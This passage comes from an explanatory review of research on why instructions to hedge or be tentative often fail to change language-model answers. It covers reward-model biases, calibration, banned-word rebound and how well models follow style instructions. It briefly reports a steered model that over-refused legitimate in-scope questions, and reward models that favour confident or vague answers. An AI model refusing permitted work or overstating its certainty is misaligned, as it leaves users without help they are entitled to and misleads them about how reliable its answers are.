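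The principle also made o3-mini more decisive on the prediction question. At p = 0.051, the model went from never choosing "more likely" to choosing it 37 times. This was the intended effect, although it would meet the definition of a reversal if read literally. A warning against thresholds should reduce confidence just below 0.05 and increase it just above, so more decisiveness doesn't always mean that a call for caution has failed.

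### Asking for a hedge or a booster

An older experiment also found that models tended to express confidence when prompted about uncertainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and three sizes of Llama 2, multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The models rarely said how certain they were unless asked. The researchers then added 48 instructions, many of which told the model to signal its certainty with a hedge or a booster.

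On average, 20% of the answers contained a booster and 14% contained a hedge. When the instructions asked only for a marker of certainty, without step-by-step reasoning, the figures were 24% and 15%. Six of the nine models used significantly more boosters than hedges. The boosters were often undeserved, because 47% of the answers that contained one were wrong. Answers with hedges were wrong 68% of the time, so the type of marker gave some indication of whether an answer was right.

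These instructions, however, called for either a hedge or a booster, not specifically for caution, so a model that wrote "I'm certain it's (A)" followed them. The experiment showed which of the two permitted options the models used more often.

The instructions probably also made the answers more tentative overall. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. People relied on plain statements 86% of the time, on answers with boosters 89% of the time and on hedged answers less than 10% of the time. If readers reacted the same way to the models' answers, 24 boosters per 100 answers would lead them to rely on less than one additional answer, while 15 hedges would lead them to rely on about 11 fewer.

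The researchers traced the preference for boosters to training on human ratings. Models without that training used more hedges than boosters, while models with it used more boosters than hedges. The researchers also scored phrases with a public reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will rate highly. Plain statements averaged 4.03, boosters 0.82 and hedges −1.86. The test responses were only openings such as "I think it's", with no answer after them, so the exact scores may not carry over to full replies.

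The ratings themselves show a smaller effect. In the datasets used to train that reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the answers that people preferred and 5.02% of those they rejected. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% compared with 2.72%). So raters tended to prefer plain statements to both hedges and boosters.

### The missing direct test

No published experiment seems to have shown that telling a model to be tentative makes its recommendation firmer. Zhou and colleagues came close to testing this, because some of their instructions asked for "expressions of uncertainty" and others for "expressions of certainty". But their published averages combine the two, so they don't show whether the requests for uncertainty produced any extra boosters.

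Liu and colleagues have already written suitable prompts, which ask for tentativeness far more openly than the accuracy request did. One gives the model "a shy and bashful personality" and tells it to use hedging language, and another says "Avoid sounding more certain than you actually are." But they studied whether a model's wording would match its confidence, not whether its advice would become firmer. The closest results on opinions come from the invitation to share caveats, and they went in the expected direction for all three models tested.

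A direct test would ask a model a question like the one about the start-up job many times under each of three conditions: no instruction, "be tentative" and "avoid inaccuracies". Researchers would score each answer separately on whether it picks an option, how firmly it does so and how many people its claims cover. If "be tentative" had an effect as large as the average in the summary study, raising the share of firm recommendations from 50% to 66%, about 150 answers per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

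## Why an instruction to be tentative can fail

There are at least six possible explanations for why an instruction to be tentative sometimes changes nothing, makes the model hedge the wrong claims, or causes a reversal. More than one may be true, and an instruction might fail for one reason with GPT-5 and for another with a small open model. But the explanations lead to different predictions, and most of the experiments that could distinguish them would be fairly cheap to run.

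### Training that rewards firm answers

Preference training often relies on a reward model trained to predict people's ratings. If raters tend to pick the more confident answer, the reward model learns to favor confidence, and so does the language model trained on its scores. *The Polite Liar* (2025) makes this argument and asserts that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one. On this account, one sentence in a prompt is too little to undo a long course of training.

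*The Polite Liar* contains no experiment, but there are now good measurements of reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on four sets of questions with known answers. The models scored responses that began either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model should score a right answer above a wrong one even when the right one is hedged. If both are wrong, it should score the hedged one higher.

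| Reward model | Fall in accuracy when the right answer is hedged, in points | Hedged wrong answer beats flat wrong answer: maths | Same comparison: trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 1.8% | 6.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.7% | 8.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 3.3% | 23.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 5.6% | 62.6% |
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 26.7% | 31.2% |

On average, hedging the right answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points. DeBERTa, an older model, lost the least, but it started at chance. The penalty for hedging a wrong answer was also severe, although AllenAI-Llama-8B usually preferred the hedged version on trivia.

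Reward models can work well without this bias. When Fein and colleagues removed the pattern in each model's internal activity that corresponded to hedging, the accuracy penalty fell to 1.8 points or less for every model, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

These results show that training with some current reward models would make a language model say "I'm not entirely sure" less often. They don't show how much less often, because the researchers didn't train language models with these reward models. The questions also contained no request for caution. A reward model might score a hedge higher when the user has asked for one, but nobody appears to have tested this.

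Other work suggests that reward models favor vagueness as well as confidence. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to make them vaguer, with many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. The four reward models they tested favored the vague versions more than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. A model trained on such scores might learn to avoid "I'm not sure" while making broader claims, which would fit the summaries that overgeneralized.

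Hedging can earn a higher reward than it deserves. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to caption images, penalizes excessive hedging so that a model can't raise its score from the judge by hedging everything. Longer captions are allowed more hedges before the penalty applies. One hedge over the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, and five multiply it by about 0.607. Developers may also penalize hedges by accident. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that penalizing long answers removes hedges, though it didn't test this directly.

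Overconfidence can also arise without training on raters' preferences. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, compared Pythia, a model trained only to predict text, with Dolly, a version of Pythia that had instruction tuning but no preference training. The models had to say what kind of causal relationship, if any, a sentence from a medical abstract described. All of them scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. But calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.13 in Pythia to 0.36 in Dolly at 7 billion parameters, and from 0.15 to 0.56 at 12 billion. Confidence was measured as the probability a model gave to its chosen option, so the result doesn't show that Dolly also wrote more firmly.

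The biggest problem for this explanation is that, although training probably affects how firmly a model writes by default, a prompt can often change that. The invitation to add caveats and the paragraph about reporting conflicts both had large effects on some models.

To test the explanation properly, researchers could train two copies of a model with rewards that differ only in how they treat uncertainty, then give both the same tentativeness instruction. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) offers a suitable reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong one. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering pays on average

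p − λ(1 − p)

which is positive only when p is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with λ = 100 only when it is more than 99% sure. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) rewards stated confidence that matches accuracy, which would suit a test of degrees of hedging. If the instruction changed both copies by the same amount, the reward would not be the reason it fails.

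### Uncertainty that doesn't reach the wording

A model may have some internal sign of its uncertainty that has little effect on its wording. Telling it to "hedge if you are unsure" would then produce hedges in more or less arbitrary places.

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, measured how closely the doubt expressed in a model's answers is linked to how much those answers vary. They used nearly the same prompt as Yona and colleagues, telling models to hedge if they were uncertain, and had a judge model score how much doubt each answer expressed. They also asked each question ten times and measured how widely the answers differed in meaning.

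The researchers then identified a direction in each model's internal activity that controlled hedging. Adding it made answers more tentative, and subtracting it made them firmer. When a model's answers varied more than its wording suggested, they added the direction in proportion to the gap.

| Model | Correlation between expressed and actual uncertainty: before | After | Questions refused: before | After |
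|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.60 | 7.8% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.39 | 16.2% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.55 | 19.1% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.60 | 0.76 | 6.1% | 10.1% |

Some of the improvement follows from the design, since the researchers supplied the missing information themselves. This makes the result useful here because it shows that these models could express more of their uncertainty when given outside information about where they were uncertain. However, part of the gain came from refusals rather than better-placed hedges.

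The correlations in the "before" column probably make the models look worse than they were. If a model answers "I don't know" all ten times, its answers have the same meaning, so the method records low uncertainty even though the wording is very uncertain. This artifact, which Ji and colleagues point out, may explain why Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of only 0.05 on one set of questions, 42.8% of which it refused to answer.

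A study of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, suggests how the link can fail. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave the model short puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one. Asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, the model should say that it "might" be. In 14% of such puzzles, the model said something equivalent to "is".

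The researchers searched the model for features, small components of its activity that they could strengthen or weaken separately. Firm wording had no dedicated features and seemed to be the default, while a small group of uncertainty features overrode it. Strengthening 20 of these corrected 32 of 34 wrongly firm answers. Suppressing the same 20 cut correct hedging from 99% to 0%, whereas suppressing 20 certainty features left the firm answers unchanged.

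If other models work this way, an instruction to be tentative will change nothing when it doesn't activate the override strongly enough. But the study tested one small model answering without step-by-step reasoning, and the uncertainty came from the puzzle rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge. Mazzaccara and colleagues also strengthened the features only on answers they already knew to be too firm. In a separate test on whether everyday events were possible, the same intervention shifted answers about improbable events more than answers about probable ones, so it doesn't simply add doubt everywhere.

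The signal isn't lost completely, either, since hedged answers in *Wrong with Confidence* were wrong more often than unhedged ones.

Researchers could test why the instruction fails by telling the model how consistent its answers are. They would ask it a question 20 times, then tell it, "You gave this answer in 11 of 20 attempts. Word it accordingly." If its hedging then matched that rate, it would mean that the model could hedge appropriately but couldn't use its own signal of uncertainty. If it still wrote "take the job" without qualification, a trained preference for firm wording would be the more likely cause.

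### Hedging as a habit of style

People sometimes hedge even when they are sure, and a model trained on their text can learn to do the same. It would then hedge in the kinds of text where people hedge, regardless of how confident it was.

*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model trained from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of classical Chinese, the literary language that Chinese writers used until the early 20th century. The model had no instruction tuning or preference training. It used expressions such as "not known" and "never heard of" at a rate of 8.3% on familiar questions and 3.5% on unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what a reader would want.

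According to the researchers, officials in these texts often say "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed, confident answer, so the model learned the phrase as part of that question-and-answer format. It had no such format to follow for unfamiliar questions, so it made things up. When asked what Bitcoin is, for instance, it wrote about the jade that feudal lords presented to the emperor.

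The model had some internal sign of which material was unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. Across 92 prompts of each kind, invented historical events had 2.39 times the perplexity of real ones. This gap grew during training, but the rate of uncertainty markers on unfamiliar questions did not increase.

The difference between 8.3% and 3.5% is weaker evidence than its p-value of 0.023 suggests. The test compared seven snapshots from a single training run, which are not independent, and the researchers didn't correct for making several comparisons. They call the result "suggestive rather than definitive". They also acknowledge that counting set phrases is a crude measure.

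Four English and three Japanese models showed no such reversal. The English models used uncertainty markers at rates of about 3% to 6% on both kinds of question, and the Japanese models almost never used them. None of the eight models hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training text entirely determines how often a model hedges, but results from eight small models in three languages can't establish that. The study also didn't instruct the models to hedge, so it is evidence about where hedging comes from, not about why a prompt fails to change it.

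English text has its own conventions. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) counted phrases in posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites included in a common training dataset.

| Phrases | Per million words in questions | Per million words in answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

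People asking for help wrote things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while those answering wrote "I think this should work for you" to be polite. A model could learn from this to hedge in helpful answers, however certain they are.

If a model's hedging follows the style of the text instead of the model's confidence, asking for more caution would lead to misplaced hedges, and the same question would get more hedges in one setting than in another. Researchers could test this by writing one question as an exam item, a forum post and a request for a medical report, checking that the model's intrinsic confidence is the same in each, and adding the same instruction to be tentative. If hedging varied with the format while confidence stayed constant, style would be the better explanation.

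### Naming the thing to avoid

If ironic rebound occurs, as Peters and Chin-Yee suggested, it could affect any instruction not to do something, such as "don't overclaim". *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) illustrated the problem in language models with a chatbot for British universities whose developer has told it not to mention American ones.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested how often such bans fail. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to complete 2,500 prompts with one word, such as the capital of France. A second version of each prompt told it not to use the expected word. The more likely the word was without the ban, the more often the model used it anyway. If P is that original probability, the fitted rate of violations is

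1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76P))

which is about 5% when P is near 0 and 45% when P is near 1.

This doesn't yet show that naming the word caused the failures, because the model might have used the word anyway. Rana therefore compared the word's probability before and after the ban. In the table, the model counts as obeying if its most likely answer avoided the word.

| Probability of the word without the ban | Did the model obey? | Average change after the ban | Prompts |
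|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Yes | −0.90 | 465 |
| 0.8 or more | No | −0.19 | 438 |
| Under 0.2 | Yes | −0.02 | 942 |
| Under 0.2 | No | +0.41 | 62 |

In the last row, the ban seems to have put the word into the answer. Across all prompts, though, the ban raised the word's probability in only 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes. In most failures, the ban lowered the probability, but not by enough. Rana also found that the model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern is not strong evidence for priming.

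*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reported a more general rebound in nine open models, several of them old and without instruction tuning. Each prompt said "do not mention" a word and then added up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The models were most likely to produce the banned word soon after the ban, and the rebound was strongest when the added text was about a related topic. However, the main measure compared the word's probability with its probability after the longest added text, and any recently mentioned word might show the same decline even without a ban. The largest recent model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no rebound.

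Applying this explanation to tentativeness requires a further inference. A model breaks a ban on the word "Paris" by writing it, but a summary can overgeneralize without containing the word "inaccuracies". An instruction such as "don't write 'clearly' or 'definitely'" would be closer to the "Paris" case. "Be tentative" names the quality the user wants, so on this account it should never have the opposite effect.

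Rana's results better fit an outcome in which the instruction has too little effect to change the answer. If a model is very likely to write "Take the start-up job", a request not to sound so certain may make that answer slightly less likely but still the most likely one, so the user would see no change.

A fair test would compare the instruction "don't use 'clearly' or 'definitely'" with "use 'may' and 'probably'", and with no instruction. If naming a word in the prompt makes the model use it more, the first instruction should increase those two boosters but not others, such as "certainly". An increase in boosters of every kind would need another explanation.

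### Caution read as something else

A model might also follow the instruction in a sense the user didn't intend. It could treat "Be accurate" as a request for more authoritative text and write like a textbook, in the present tense and with few qualifications. That would explain why the summaries became broader after a request for accuracy.

The similar effect of the step-by-step prompt on DeepSeek and GPT-4o gives this some indirect support. Perhaps both models responded to either prompt as they would to a request for a better answer, by producing what their training had rewarded. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied reward models and the data used to train them. When only one of two answers in that data contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time, and the reward models favored jargon more than people did. If "better" partly means "sounds more expert", asking for care could make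 a model's answers sound more expert rather than more careful.

A phrase expressing certainty can also affect a model in ways its dictionary meaning wouldn't suggest. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the capitals of countries and began its answer with various phrases. Answers that began with "We realize it's" were 14% accurate, while those that began with many other phrases were 100% accurate. Answers that began with "I'm 100% sure" or a similar claim also tended to be less accurate than those that began with a claim of "90%". One possible reason is that people rarely use "100%" to express total certainty. In a sample of 100 uses from training text, only three expressed it, and 44 were negated, as in "not always 100% reliable". The study used older models, and the phrases opened the answer instead of instructing the model how to write it.

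A model can also misread the instruction by claiming caution without showing any. Asked to be careful about the start-up offer, it might reply, "Looking at this cautiously, you should take the job," which is as firm a recommendation as before. The minister's formula in classical Chinese is similar, since the speaker professes ignorance and then answers in full. No experiment seems to have measured how often current models do this.

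To check whether a model understands the instruction, researchers could show it several prepared answers to the same question, from narrow and tentative to broad and firm, and ask which best follows "be accurate" or "be tentative". A model that picked the broad answer would have misread the instruction. If it picked the narrow answer but wrote a broad one itself, it would have understood the instruction and failed for another reason. Researchers could also try a more explicit instruction, such as "make no claims about people who weren't in the study", which should fix a misreading but do little about a trained preference for firm answers.

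### No room to hedge more, or a change the measure misses

An instruction to be tentative may sometimes appear to fail only because the answer already has a caveat in every sentence, which leaves little room for more. This seems plausible for relationship advice, where models hedge far more than people do. In *Demands Are All You Need*, however, an invitation to share caveats still clearly increased hedging on opinion questions. The factual questions had the opposite limit, since their answers contained almost no hedges that a demand for a straight answer could remove.

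The other possibility is that the wording changed without changing the measure. Mazzaccara and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to express uncertainty in three ways on the same 300 puzzles, which had no certain answer. They then strengthened the same 20 uncertainty features on the answers that were wrongly firm.

| How the model could express uncertainty | Wrongly certain answers | Corrected by strengthening the features |
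|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
| A score from 1 to 5, with 5 for certain | 80% | 1 of 241 |

The same change inside the model appears to succeed almost completely in the first row and to have no effect in the last. The model already gave the score of 5 an average probability of 0.95 on its errors, so the features could barely change it. An experimenter who used only the scores would conclude that the intervention had failed.

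Part of the 80% may come from an ambiguous question. The prompt asked for confidence in "the answer to the yes/no question" and made the model give a score without answering first. A model could therefore report a 5 because it was completely certain that nobody can tell where the pencil is.

Measures based on readers have a different weakness, which is that people interpret the same hedge differently. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews studies in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. If an instruction changes "likely" to "possible", some readers will notice a large difference and others none. Multiple-choice tests can also hide a change if none of the options expresses doubt.

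To find out why an instruction to be tentative had no effect, researchers could ask the model to be firmer as well as more tentative, and score the same answers with several measures. If the model becomes firmer when asked but not more tentative, its default answers are probably already as tentative as they can get. If only some measures show a change, the problem is in the measurement. If no measure shows a change in either direction, the model is not responding to the instructions.

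### Which explanation fits which outcome

The best-supported explanation is for misplaced hedges, which seem to occur because a model's uncertainty has too little influence on its wording. Reversals have the weakest explanations, because the two that could account for them directly, naming and misreading, rest mostly on experiments with other kinds of instruction.

| Explanation | No change | Misplaced hedges | Reversal |
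|---|---|---|---|
| Training rewards firm answers | Yes, if the prompt is too weak | Not by itself | Only if the prompt makes the model pursue those rewards harder |
| Uncertainty doesn't reach the wording | Yes, if the override stays inactive | Yes | No |
| Hedging is a habit of style | Yes, in kinds of text that rarely hedge | Yes | Only if the prompt prompts a firmer style |
| Naming the thing to avoid | Yes, if the ban has too little effect | No | Yes, if the prompt names what it forbids |
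| Caution read as something else | Yes, if the model only claims to be careful | Yes | Yes |
| No room for more, or an insensitive measure | Yes | No | No, though a poor measure could show a false one |

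## What these failures show about instruction following

Results like these can suggest that language models don't reliably follow instructions about style. The argument goes as follows:

1. A model that follows instructions changes its behavior in the direction asked.
2. Some models, when told to be cautious, don't.
3. Their instruction following is therefore unreliable for style.

The conclusion may well be true, but the argument for it is weak. It assumes that an instruction to be tentative asks for one clear change, that one wording of the instruction can represent all others, and that following instructions is a single ability.

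### Whether the instruction asked for a clear change

Many tentativeness instructions don't specify whether the model should hedge more or less, so a model that doesn't hedge more hasn't necessarily failed to follow them. For example, it could follow a permission, a conditional command, a request for accuracy or the warning about p-values without adding any hedges.

When instructed explicitly about caveats or conflicting evidence, most models shifted in the requested direction. Most of the apparent disobedience occurred when the instruction wasn't clearly a request for more hedging.

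### One wording can't stand for all

A model may also obey an instruction in one wording and ignore it in another. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, using a requirement with only one correct meaning, the number of words in an answer. They asked 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 100 simple questions and required answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The table gives results for 11 models and leaves out two Gemini models with output problems.

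| Wording (N is the required number) | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" | 50.1% |
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 49.5% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words" | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 28.9% |
| "Use no word count except N" | 18.7% |

The last row comes from a second run, in which the plain wording scored 49.2%.

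Some of these sentences are awkward, but unclear wording probably doesn't explain all the failures. Five people all agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" required exactly N words, and the models still followed it 12.2 points less often than the plain wording. The wording also changed the models' ranking, with Claude Opus 4.8 falling from first with the plain instruction to fifth with "Use no word count except N".

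No simple rule about wording explains the results. The double negative in the first row did no harm, but moving the number to the end of a positive sentence lowered the score by 18.2 points in a test of nine models. When models had to answer in JSON, a strict data format, "avoid" did better than the plain wording (20.6% versus 13.1%).

A researcher who tries only "don't overclaim" could therefore get a different result from one who tries "be tentative", even if both intend the same thing. Results might vary more than they do for word-count instructions, because the two phrases don't mean exactly the same thing.

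### Four things a prompt can achieve

"Following an instruction" can mean at least four things. For the woman with the start-up offer, they would look like this:

| What the prompt achieves | Example |
|---|---|
| Obeying a checkable rule | "Under 100 words" gives an answer of 90 words |
| Moving a quality in the right direction | "Be more tentative" turns "take the job" into something softer |
| Moving it by the right amount | "Be slightly more tentative" gives "I would probably take the job" and not "I really can't say" |
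| Leaving everything else unchanged | The answer recommends the same job, gives the same pay difference and is no longer than before |

Most of the experiments on hedging tested only the second of these, and models can succeed at any one without succeeding at the next.

### Following rules without changing manner

In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on checkable rules, such as length limits and output formats. They also told each model to solve school maths problems as a student who was good or bad at maths. Like hedging, playing a weak student requires a model to sound less expert than it normally does, though it involves more than style.

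| Model | Checkable rules followed | Maths score as a strong student | Maths score as a weak student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.8% | 91.0% | 88.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 66.9% | 92.5% | 91.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.3% | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8% | 83.5% | 43.0% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 78.9% | 89.0% | 19.0% |

Qwen-2.5-32B followed over two-thirds of the rules, but its maths score dropped by only half a point when it played a weak student. The two abilities are related, since the two models that followed the most rules also played the weak student best. But within the Qwen family, larger models followed more rules without playing the weak student any better.

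Dong and colleagues attribute this to training that makes models into helpful, articulate assistants. To strengthen the system prompt against that default, they had each model score every possible next word twice, once with the custom prompt and once with a standard one such as "You are a helpful assistant". They then exaggerated the difference:

new score = custom + α × (custom − standard)

Raising α from 0, where the custom prompt works as usual, to 1 lowered Qwen-2.5-14B's score as a weak student from 91.0% to 31.5% and left its score as a strong student almost unchanged, at 90.0%. The prompt must therefore have been pushing the model in the right direction, but too weakly to change most of its answers. Similarly, when a model gives the same firm recommendation after being told to "be tentative", the instruction might have had an effect that was too weak to change the recommendation.

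Another instruction can compete with the one under test. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 41 pairs of incompatible rules on matters such as format, word choice and tone. Every model obeyed the rules at least 94% of the time when nothing conflicted with them. When the system prompt required one thing and the user the opposite, the share of answers that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96% across models. A bank that tests its cautious system prompt only on neutral questions would learn little about what happens when a customer types "just tell me". A firm answer to that customer wouldn't show that the model ignores instructions, because it may be following the user's, as Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 10% score, usually did.

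Some evidence suggests the opposite, that style is easier to control than format. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports near-perfect scores for every model on the instruction "use positive language". On an instruction to structure the text into lists with dashes, scores ranged from 0.07 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.99 for one of the Llama 3 models. But chatbots tend to write positively anyway, so a high score doesn't show that the instruction changed the text.

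### The right direction, the wrong amount

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked models to write stories at a given level of formality between 0 and 1, then measured the results with a separate scoring program. Larger models matched the request more closely, but even a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters missed by about 0.25 on average. The researchers note that choosing levels at random would miss by 0.33. A better comparison is a model that ignores the request and writes every story at 0.5, which would also miss by 0.25.

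Gemma3-4B did very well on instructions it could check, such as producing an even or odd number or a string of a given length, but the formality of its writing was often far from the level requested.

Feedback didn't reliably fix this. When a model missed the target, Cheng and colleagues told it the level they had asked for and the level it had produced, for up to five turns. The models often overshot in the other direction. Examples helped more for two of the three models tested this way. With five examples and five turns, Qwen3-4B had a median error of only 0.09.

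People normally specify an amount with a word, not a number. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) tested how one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, interprets ten such words. The model read that architects should spend "slightly more" time on innovation, or "considerably more", and so on, and then had to set the share of their time spent on it. Tabach tested each word 30 times.

The ten words produced only five typical values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" always gave 50%. "Moderately" gave only 45%, perhaps because the model treated it as an instruction to be moderate. "Drastically" and "dramatically" gave 70%. The model roughly kept the order of the words but lost most of the finer distinctions between them.

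When the prompt also gave the current share, that number usually mattered more than the word. With a starting share of 75%, all ten words gave 80%. With a starting share of 89%, "slightly" always produced a small increase, but the stronger words "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" never changed the share, typically because the model replied that the shares had to add up to 100%. "Drastically" usually raised the share to about 91%, as if it meant "as far as possible".

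Tabach didn't test people on the same task, and many might also treat "slightly" and "somewhat" as the same. The experiment also didn't include a plain request for "more time", so 50% may just be what this model chooses whenever someone asks for an increase. Still, a developer who changes "be slightly more cautious" to "be somewhat more cautious" can't count on any difference. Nobody seems to have tested whether tentativeness works like the time shares, but if it does, the result will also depend on how much the answer already hedges.

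### Changes nobody asked for

A prompt can change one quality of a text by the right amount and still change others. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured these side effects by having models rewrite news articles, social media posts, passages from novels and film or TV synopses, with prompts such as "make this slightly more formal". They used fixed formulas to score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length.

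Their method separates two kinds of error. Suppose a user wants reading difficulty to rise by 0.3 and formality to stay the same, but the model raises difficulty by 0.4 and formality by 0.3. It has overshot the requested change by 0.1, so

error in amount = 0.1 / 0.3 ≈ 0.33

The text has moved a total distance of √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, of which the unwanted part is 0.3, so

side effects = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

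Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change. The median error fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Side effects hardly improved. Even the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median side effect of 0.718, which means the typical rewrite moved about as far in unwanted directions as in the requested one.

The figure of 0.718 probably overstates the problem. Each request named three of the four qualities, so a model that changed all three in the wrong proportions got a high side-effect score without changing anything the user wanted left alone. A simpler comparison still supports the main finding. When a prompt asked for harder text and didn't mention formality, Llama 3.3 70B also made the text more formal. Its total error was larger when the prompt asked for harder but less formal text (0.535) than for harder and more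 formal text (0.404).

Chang and colleagues tried several other prompts on the smaller Llama model, with and without a sentence telling it not to change anything else. Side effects remained high with all of them. The researchers then trained the same model on requests to change either reading difficulty or formality, using different rewards:

| Reward used in training | Error in amount | Side effects |
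|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| For the right amount only | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| For avoiding side effects only | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| For both | 0.294 | 0.160 |

A model that changed nothing would have an error in amount of 1 and no side effects. The original model was close to that, and it copied the text unchanged in 13.2% of cases. Rewarding only the correct amount more than doubled the side effects, while rewarding only the absence of side effects made the error in amount much worse. These results are strong evidence that getting the amount right and avoiding side effects are separate abilities, at least in this model.

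Strengthening the system prompt had side effects too. When Dong and colleagues raised α from 1 to 2, Qwen-2.5-14B's score as a weak student fell further, to 11.0%, but so did its score as a strong student, to 75.5%. In another test, they told Llama-3.1-8B to refuse questions outside its assigned subject. With α = 2, it refused 80.7% of these, up from 17.9%, but accepted only 43.9% of the questions it should have answered, down from 98.9%.

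In the experiments on hedging, the clearest sign of a side effect was that agents became less accurate when they had to report conflicting evidence. Experiments that score only the amount of hedging would not detect this drop.

### Whether the request is to blame

A defender of the models could reply that people shouldn't expect precise results from vague requests. "Be careful" doesn't specify how careful, and two human advisers would probably interpret it differently. Chang and colleagues accept that some of the models' error in amount may have arisen because nobody had told them how large a "slight" change was.

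Even a number can be vague in this sense. Cheng and colleagues asked models for a formality of, say, 0.7 on a scale defined by a scoring program the models had never seen. People would struggle with that too. Examples helped, which suggests that the models partly lacked information about the scale.

Vagueness is a poor explanation for other failures. "Exactly eight words" is a precise requirement, yet a model can obey it in one wording but not in another. It is also clear which way a weak student's maths score should go.

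Prompting also works well for many kinds of style. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compares prompts with activation steering, which adds a direction to a model's internal activity while it writes. The study tested 50 behaviors on Llama 3.1 8B, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behavior.

| Behavior | Prompt | Activation steering |
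|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Activation steering also damaged the rest of the answer much more than prompting did. Average relevance was 44.0, against about 80 for prompts, and coherence was 49.3, against about 88. The researchers tried a wide range of strengths, so these averages may include settings nobody would use in practice. Newer methods do better. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that its best version outperformed prompting on three models, although a simpler version couldn't reproduce the effect of every type of instruction. But *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) summarizes earlier comparisons in which prompting remained a strong baseline and often balanced control and text quality better.

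High scores for acting like a pirate show that a prompt can produce a strong version of a style, but not that it can produce a mild one, which is usually what someone wants from "be tentative". *From Instruction to Output* (2026), a survey of prompting, similarly concludes that prompts are effective for adjusting one quality, such as formality or tone, but that adjusting several at once is still difficult.

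Newer models may also follow these instructions better. Many of the models in these experiments are small or old, and larger ones were better at getting the amount right. But Zhan and colleagues found that wording had large effects in a group that included some 2026 models, though they ran GPT-5.5 with reasoning off. *ComplexIF* (2026) tested 14 models on a November benchmark that has both format rules and open-ended instructions, and reported that the benchmark is "far from solved." No published study seems to have tested all four achievements on the newest models.

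A model doesn't reliably follow an instruction to hedge more if it fails to add hedges when the instruction is clear, the answer has room for them, and several wordings of the instruction give the same result. Concluding that the model doesn't reliably follow style instructions in general would require similar tests of other qualities.

### Describing a model's character in words

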